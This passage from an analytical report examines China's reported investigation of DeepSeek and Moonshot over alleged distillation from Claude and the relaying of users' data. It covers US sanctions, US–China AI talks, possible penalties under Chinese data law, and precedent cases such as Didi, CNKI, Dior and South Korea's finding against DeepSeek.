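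The Commerce Ministry is the most prominent body to argue that such accusations serve American power and American companies. In its September reply, it said Washington had tied the interests of individual companies and investors to national security by having security agencies publish the advisory. It also suspected that the accusations were meant to support the companies' regional restrictions. The ministry was writing about the advisory, but its argument applies at least as well to a report that Anthropic wrote itself.

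The timing could support this suspicion, because Anthropic published its report two days after the agencies published and less than two weeks before President Xi Jinping began a state visit to Washington. But as Stan notes, the report covered many kinds of misuse that Anthropic had found between December 2025 and August 2026, so the date may reflect the end of that period. No evidence has emerged that Anthropic and the agencies coordinated their publications, although Anthropic had been sharing information with authorities.

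Anthropic's examples of exposed police and military data probably hurt its competitors DeepSeek and Moonshot more than the accusation of copying did. China's government had defended the companies against that accusation for months, but it had no comparable reason to defend them for exposing such data. Whether or not Anthropic intended it, the examples gave the government its own complaint against them.

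An accusation can be true even if the accuser has a motive to publish it, and the Chinese government seems to have recognised this. It dismissed the American agencies' charge within about a day but, if The Information's account is right, sent officials to check Anthropic's accusation.

Other critics of American policy accept that distillation happens but doubt that governments can prevent it. Semafor's technology editor argued that the United States "can't stop software at the border" and should strengthen its own defences instead.

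### American sanctions up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, the United States does not appear to have sanctioned DeepSeek or Moonshot, or put either on the Entity List, for distillation. It has taken other measures against Chinese AI companies, and some are easy to mistake for the sanctions Bessent threatened.

On 19 October, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, the Associated Press reported in *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026). They included Ding's start-up, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and MiraclePlus, an incubator that had given it seed money. A jury had convicted Ding in January of stealing trade secrets from Google. The accusations against DeepSeek and Moonshot instead concern answers collected from a chatbot, and no court has made a comparable finding against either company.

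In the same month, the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese companies' AI products. China's Commerce Ministry condemned both measures on 20 October, according to *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The ministry said that Chinese AI companies had always offered safe and reliable services to users worldwide and obeyed the laws of their host countries. Its statement came four weeks after the reported investigation of two of those companies over their handling of data. The ministry did not mention the investigation, and it did not strictly contradict the CAC because it was talking about foreign laws.

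A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November may affect Moonshot more than any other measure. It uses a licence requirement to limit Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Kratsios accused Moonshot of using this kind of access in Thailand, but the rule applies to Chinese companies generally, whether or not they have distilled anything.

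Unnamed people told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Zhipu missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, according to one of the newspaper's sources. A shortage of chips could make it more attractive to relay customers' questions to another company's model, although stronger defences would make this harder.

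### The dialogue between the two governments

Pakistan Today's *US-China AI dispute threatens safety dialogue* (2026) warned that the accusations and threatened sanctions in the July dispute could derail AI safety talks planned for September.

China and the United States still held their first dialogue on AI, during a round of trade talks in the United States. China's Commerce Ministry announced this on 24 September, two days after the investigation became public, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that during Xi's state visit from 23 to 25 September, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House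 called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

Xi's visit to Washington may have given the CAC a reason to keep the investigation quiet, because officially announcing it that week would have drawn attention to an American company's accusations. The two Chinese accounts of the September agreements mention neither distillation nor the alleged data leak.

China continued to support the talks afterwards. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that China was willing to keep communicating through the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing AI worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). When the Commerce Ministry condemned the American measures in October, it still urged Washington to make good use of the dialogue.

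In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China should have no illusions about their differences over AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. It is unclear whether a leak like the one Anthropic describes would count as a serious incident. If it did, the American government could warn China that a state-owned company's passwords had reached Claude, so that the company could change them, though the warning would also reveal to the Chinese government what an American company had seen.

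Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American limits on computing power took effect. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. It adds that China's own record of the meeting gives little more detail. An agreement on the dangers of advanced AI and its military use would not change the dispute over distillation.

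## What penalties are possible, and what has come of the investigation?

As of 5 December 2026, no outcome of the investigation is publicly known. The CAC has not announced a fine, correction order or app removal for DeepSeek or Moonshot over the alleged relaying, and no news outlet appears to have reported one. The CAC also has not published new guidance on using foreign models inside Chinese chatbots. The last reports on the case's status date from 22 to 24 September, when the investigation was open and the CAC had not decided on a penalty.

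It is too early to conclude much from the silence. A formal case usually has a 90-day limit, which would end on 10 December if the CAC opened one on 11 September, the day after Anthropic's report, or on 21 December if it opened one on 22 September. The CAC can extend the limit in complex cases, and an informal inquiry has no deadline.

### What DeepSeek and Moonshot have done since September

Both companies have continued to operate much as they did before the investigation. Their English privacy policies predate it, so neither policy includes changes made in response.

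In October, DeepSeek and MiniMax won approval for worldwide use of their models, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026), which cited Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The reported approval concerns technology exports and does not mean the data investigation has ended. On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. According to 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026), the two companies had since completed the registration for releasing their models openly and licensing them abroad.

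The proposed controls, which the CAC did not issue, cover Chinese models that go abroad, for example when a foreign company installs one on its own servers. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that they don't cover foreigners who use a model through a website, app or API. They also don't cover questions that Chinese users send to Claude. Nobody has reported that Moonshot applied for approval, so its absence from the announcement doesn't show that it failed to get it.

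The registration suggests that the investigation had not made DeepSeek an outcast. A month after officials reportedly questioned its staff, a state-affiliated account cited DeepSeek as proof that "AI companies can continue with their commercialization efforts as usual" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). On 20 October, DeepSeek also published the code of the software that runs its models. Its service had broken down on 15 October, according to a headline on 第一财经, but no report appears to link the outage to the CAC.

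Moonshot has continued to prepare for a stock market listing in Hong Kong. In July, according to *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company told investors that it could list within six months, and a new funding round valued it at more than $30 billion. *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026) reported that its valuation had risen to about $50 billion by early October. *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (Euronews, 2026) reported that DeepSeek was also raising capital.

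The higher valuation may be weak evidence of how investors judged the investigation. In August, *消息称月之暗面将完成Pre-IPO融资，正调整公司架构* (杨, 2026) reported that Moonshot expected to close its last round before the listing on 27 August. If that round produced the $50 billion figure, investors may have agreed on the price before Anthropic published its accusations.

It is also unclear whether the investigation delayed Moonshot's listing. On 4 September, 金融界's *月之暗面据悉计划今年在香港进行IPO 寻求募资至多50亿美元* (2026) reported that Moonshot planned to list in 2026. A month later, the plan was for the first quarter of 2027, but 杨 had already given late 2026 or the first quarter of 2027 as the likely date. 香港商報's *【新股最前線】月之暗面據報完成最後一輪融資 估值500億美元 擬明年首季來港上市* (2026) says the investigation added to worries about Moonshot's governance and security, and that its effect on the valuation and timetable was unclear.

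A formal case could block Moonshot's listing. Rules that China's securities regulator introduced in 2023 bar a Chinese company from listing overseas, including in Hong Kong, while the authorities have a formal case open against it for a suspected crime or major violation. An informal inquiry does not trigger the ban. Moonshot is still preparing to list, which suggests that it faces no formal case or expects any case to be over by the spring. This is weak evidence, because a company can meet investors while it waits for approval.

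The listing could also bring the first official confirmation of the investigation. Moonshot filed its application confidentially in early September, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026), so the public cannot read it yet. Before selling shares, Moonshot must publish a prospectus, which would normally have to disclose any investigation important to investors.

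### What the law allows

The CAC can choose among several laws, depending on which duties it finds the companies breached. The table gives the main penalties.

| Law and breach | Ordinary case | Serious case | Fines for the managers responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIPL: mishandling personal information, including exporting it unlawfully | Correction order, warning, confiscation of gains, suspension of the app. A fine of up to 1 million yuan if the company refuses to correct the problem | Up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. Suspension of business or loss of licences | 10,000–100,000 yuan, or 100,000–1 million yuan in a serious case |
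| Data Security Law: exporting important data unlawfully | Correction order, warning, possible fine of 100,000–1 million yuan | 1–10 million yuan. Suspension of business or loss of licences | 10,000–100,000 yuan, or 100,000–1 million yuan in a serious case |
| Interim Measures for generative AI: breaches that no other law punishes | Warning, public criticism, correction order | Suspension of the service | None |

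Under PIPL, a company that commits an ordinary breach pays no fine if it corrects the problem when told to. For example, if the CAC found that Moonshot had sent a few hundred people's contact details abroad without separate consent, it could order Moonshot to stop, and the case would end if Moonshot obeyed. PIPL does not define a serious case, so the CAC has broad discretion. It could treat a case as serious because of the number of people affected, the sensitivity of the data or the use of resellers with stolen payment cards.

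The Data Security Law sets a lower maximum fine than PIPL, although the data it protects may matter more to the state. A company that exported a map of a province's substations, as important data, would face at most 10 million yuan, while one that exported millions of shoppers' addresses could face 50 million or more. A breach involving core data, the highest grade, carries a separate fine of 2 to 10 million yuan if it endangers national security. If a single transfer broke both laws, the CAC could not add the fines together, because China's Administrative Penalty Law allows only one fine for the same act, under whichever law sets the higher amount.

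Under the law, confiscation covers money a company received from the breach. Programmers paid DeepSeek for answers that Claude allegedly wrote, so the CAC could try to seize those fees. It would be much harder to seize the value of a model that improved by training on the same answers, because that value is not a payment.

A correction order could matter more to users than a fine. The CAC could order Moonshot to cut its links to resellers, delete the saved exchanges and name any outside model in its terms, but it could not make Anthropic delete anything.

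PIPL also allows the CAC to temporarily bar the managers responsible from serving as directors or senior executives. Losing its founders this way would be awkward for a company like Moonshot, which is about to ask investors for up to $5 billion. Users can also sue for damages, and the company then has to prove that it was not at fault.

The CAC must pass suspected crimes to the police. Illegally providing personal information to others can bring up to three years in prison, or up to seven in especially serious cases. China's highest court and prosecutors set the threshold for location data as low as 50 records, and the Chengdu archive could easily contain more than 50 sightings of one person. But prosecutors would have to show that someone at Moonshot knowingly provided the data, which is difficult if software forwarded the file without anyone reading it. Passing state secrets to a foreign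 organisation carries much heavier sentences, up to life imprisonment, or death if the harm is especially grave, but prosecutors would again have to prove what the staff knew. Nobody has reported a criminal investigation of either company.

### How large could a fine be?

The 5% limit exceeds 50 million yuan once a company's yearly turnover passes 1 billion yuan. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot publishes its turnover. The nearest figure for Moonshot is its annual recurring revenue, which projects current income from subscriptions and similar contracts over a year. 信報財經新聞's *新股IPO丨月之暗面傳擬最快半年內來港上市* cites a Bloomberg report that this reached $300 million in June 2026. Moonshot was growing quickly, so it probably earned much less than that in 2025.

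If, for example, the company's turnover in the relevant year was $300 million, or 2.1 billion yuan at 7 yuan to the dollar, 5% would be 105 million yuan ($15 million). If turnover was 700 million yuan, 5% would be only 35 million yuan, so the CAC could use the 50 million yuan limit instead.

The timing of a decision may affect the maximum fine. PIPL does not specify whether the "previous year" is the year before the breach or the year before the penalty. A decision in December 2026 would use 2025 turnover either way. If the decision came in January 2027, the CAC could argue for using turnover from 2026, when demand for Kimi jumped.

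A $15 million fine would be 0.3% of the $5 billion that Moonshot hopes to raise. Losing permission to sign up new users, or missing the listing, would cost the company far more.

### Didi, 2021–2022

Didi, China's dominant ride-hailing company, received the country's largest data penalty so far. On 2 July 2021, two days after Didi listed its shares in New York, the CAC's cybersecurity review office announced a review of the company on national security grounds. On 4 July, the CAC ordered app stores to remove Didi's app.

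On 21 July 2022, more than a year after the review began, the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan, about 4.6% of its 2021 turnover. It also fined the chief executive, Cheng Wei, and the president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan each, the most that PIPL allows. The CAC relied on PIPL, the Data Security Law and the Cybersecurity Law. It listed 16 violations going back to 2015, including collecting almost 12 million screenshots from users' phones and the facial recognition data of 107 million passengers. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022, and its app returned to Chinese stores in January 2023.

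In both the Didi case and this one, Beijing feared that sensitive Chinese data could end up in American hands. But the conduct was quite different, as the CAC punished Didi mainly for collecting too much data about its own users and storing it badly. The CAC said it had also found serious national security problems, but it did not publish them or announce that Didi had sent data to the United States.

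The CAC also began the Didi case differently, announcing the review on the first day and removing the app within the week. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's apps have stayed available, which suggests that the CAC does not consider the risk urgent or thinks the relaying has stopped.

### CNKI, 2022–2023

CNKI runs China's main database of academic papers, which most Chinese universities use. The cybersecurity review office announced a review of CNKI on 24 June 2022, saying that it held important data from fields such as defence, telecommunications and finance, as well as sensitive information about major research projects.

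The CAC fined CNKI 50 million yuan under PIPL and the Cybersecurity Law on 1 September 2023, a little over 14 months later. Its announcement did not mention a leak of defence research. It found that 14 of CNKI's apps had collected personal information unnecessarily or without consent, had not published their collection rules, or had given users no way to delete their accounts.

The material involved is more like CNKI's than Didi's, because specialists upload confidential work to chatbots much as they submit research to a database. But the CAC did not publicly accuse CNKI of sending data abroad.

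In both cases, the CAC opened its review on national security grounds and then published a penalty for personal information violations. It could do the same with Moonshot. It might publish only a finding that Moonshot had shared users' details without separate consent, and leave out the cameras in Chengdu. Readers could then wrongly conclude that the military allegation had proved false.

### Dior, 2025

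In the most legally similar case, the Chinese police, rather than the CAC, investigated Dior's Shanghai company and penalised it under PIPL. The company had told customers in May 2025 that an outsider had gained access to their data. A cybersecurity centre under the Ministry of Public Security announced the penalty on 9 September.

The police found that Dior had sent customers' personal information to its headquarters in France without a security assessment, standard contract or certification. It had not fully told customers what the headquarters would do with the information, and had not obtained their separate consent. It had also failed to protect the information with measures such as encryption. The announcement did not specify the size of the penalty or whether it included a fine.

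A case against Moonshot could start from the same list. If Moonshot relayed personal information to Claude, the CAC would ask which export route it had used and what its customers had agreed to. Dior sent its data to its parent company, which could have signed a standard contract, but Moonshot allegedly sent data through a reseller with fraudulent accounts to a company that bars Chinese customers.

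In Dior's case, the police started by investigating a leak but ended up penalising the company for older, routine data transfers that had nothing to do with the intruder. Investigators who search DeepSeek's or Moonshot's servers for links to Claude may likewise find other transfers that Anthropic never knew about.

### South Korea's finding against DeepSeek, 2025

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, has already found that DeepSeek sent users' questions to another company without their consent. DeepSeek stopped new downloads of its app there on 15 February 2025, after the commission raised concerns. On 24 April, the commission announced that DeepSeek had transferred users' data to companies in China and the United States without telling users or getting their consent.

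The data included users' prompts, which DeepSeek had sent, along with information about their devices, to Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by TikTok's parent, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it used the company's services to improve security and the user experience. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts on 10 April, two weeks before the commission published its findings.

The commission acted under South Korea's own privacy law. It recommended that DeepSeek delete the questions it had transferred and establish a proper legal basis for sending data abroad. It did not fine the company. The app returned to South Korean app stores on 28 April, about ten weeks after it disappeared.

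This is the only one of the four cases that involves a chatbot and one of the two companies. It shows that DeepSeek had once failed to tell users where their questions went, and that a regulator had warned it about this more than a year before the alleged relaying. If the CAC confirms Anthropic's account, DeepSeek would struggle to present the lack of notice as an oversight.

The finding does not show that DeepSeek sent questions to Claude. The commission said that Volcano Engine received the questions, but did not say that Volcano Engine answered them. A company can carelessly share text with a cloud supplier without secretly replacing its own model.

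### A quiet correction

The CAC could tell both companies to stop any relaying and check that they have done so, without publishing anything itself. A summons is designed for this, and PIPL's lighter penalties allow it. The Administrative Penalty Law also lets an agency waive the penalty for a first offence that did little harm if the company promptly corrected it. DeepSeek has reason to cooperate, and in South Korea it changed its practice before the regulator had finished.

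Events since September fit this outcome. The companies are still operating, DeepSeek has completed its export registration, and Moonshot is preparing to sell shares. A quiet ending would also spare the Chinese government from confirming an American company's accusation. But outsiders would see the same things if the investigation were still running or had found no breach.

The seriousness of the alleged leak makes a quiet correction less likely. If working passwords to a state company's systems reached a foreign competitor, it would be hard to argue that the harm was minor. The CAC could still discipline the companies informally, for example by delaying approval of a new model.

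Small changes might show that a company had made a correction. Moonshot might name a foreign supplier in its privacy policy, or state that only registered models answer Kimi users. DeepSeek might tell programmers that it never forwards requests from coding harnesses.

### A published penalty

All three Chinese cases ended with a public announcement. The Administrative Penalty Law requires agencies to publish penalties that have "a certain social influence", which a fine on DeepSeek or Moonshot would surely have. If the CAC had already fined either company, it would probably have said so, unless it considered the details secret.

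Judging by the length of earlier cases, a penalty could still come. Dior's case took about four months. Counting from 22 September, this investigation would end in October 2027 if it took as long as Didi's, and in late November 2027 if it took as long as CNKI's. The Didi and CNKI cases both involved a cybersecurity review, which can take longer than an ordinary data investigation.

Moonshot's listing could push the CAC either to decide the case before the sale or to avoid imposing a large penalty then. An early decision would let investors know what they were buying and remove the obstacle of an open case. But a large penalty just before the sale would damage one of China's most prominent AI companies. According to 杨, Moonshot had been bringing in state-backed investors to help win regulators' approval.

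### New rules for the whole industry

The CAC could also decide that the problem goes beyond two companies. It reportedly summoned all seven that Anthropic named, and it can act on a large scale. In the first phase of its campaign against AI abuses this spring, it dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products, according to 东方财富网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The campaign's targets included failure to register models.

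AI companies tend to respond quickly when the rules change. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew user-created characters from their Doubao and Qwen chatbots before rules on humanlike AI took effect on 15 July. A rule on relaying could require chatbot companies to name every model that answers their users, or bring back the 2024 ban on serving the public with unregistered models.

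The Ministry of State Security warned about resellers in June, three months before Anthropic's accusations, according to *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026). The warning was only advice, and neither the ministry nor the CAC appears to have followed it with a binding rule by early December.

The CAC can impose a penalty and also write new rules. In July 2021, eight days after it announced the Didi review, it proposed requiring a security review for any platform that held the personal information of more than a million users and wanted to list in a foreign country. The rule took effect in February 2022, five months before the CAC fined Didi.
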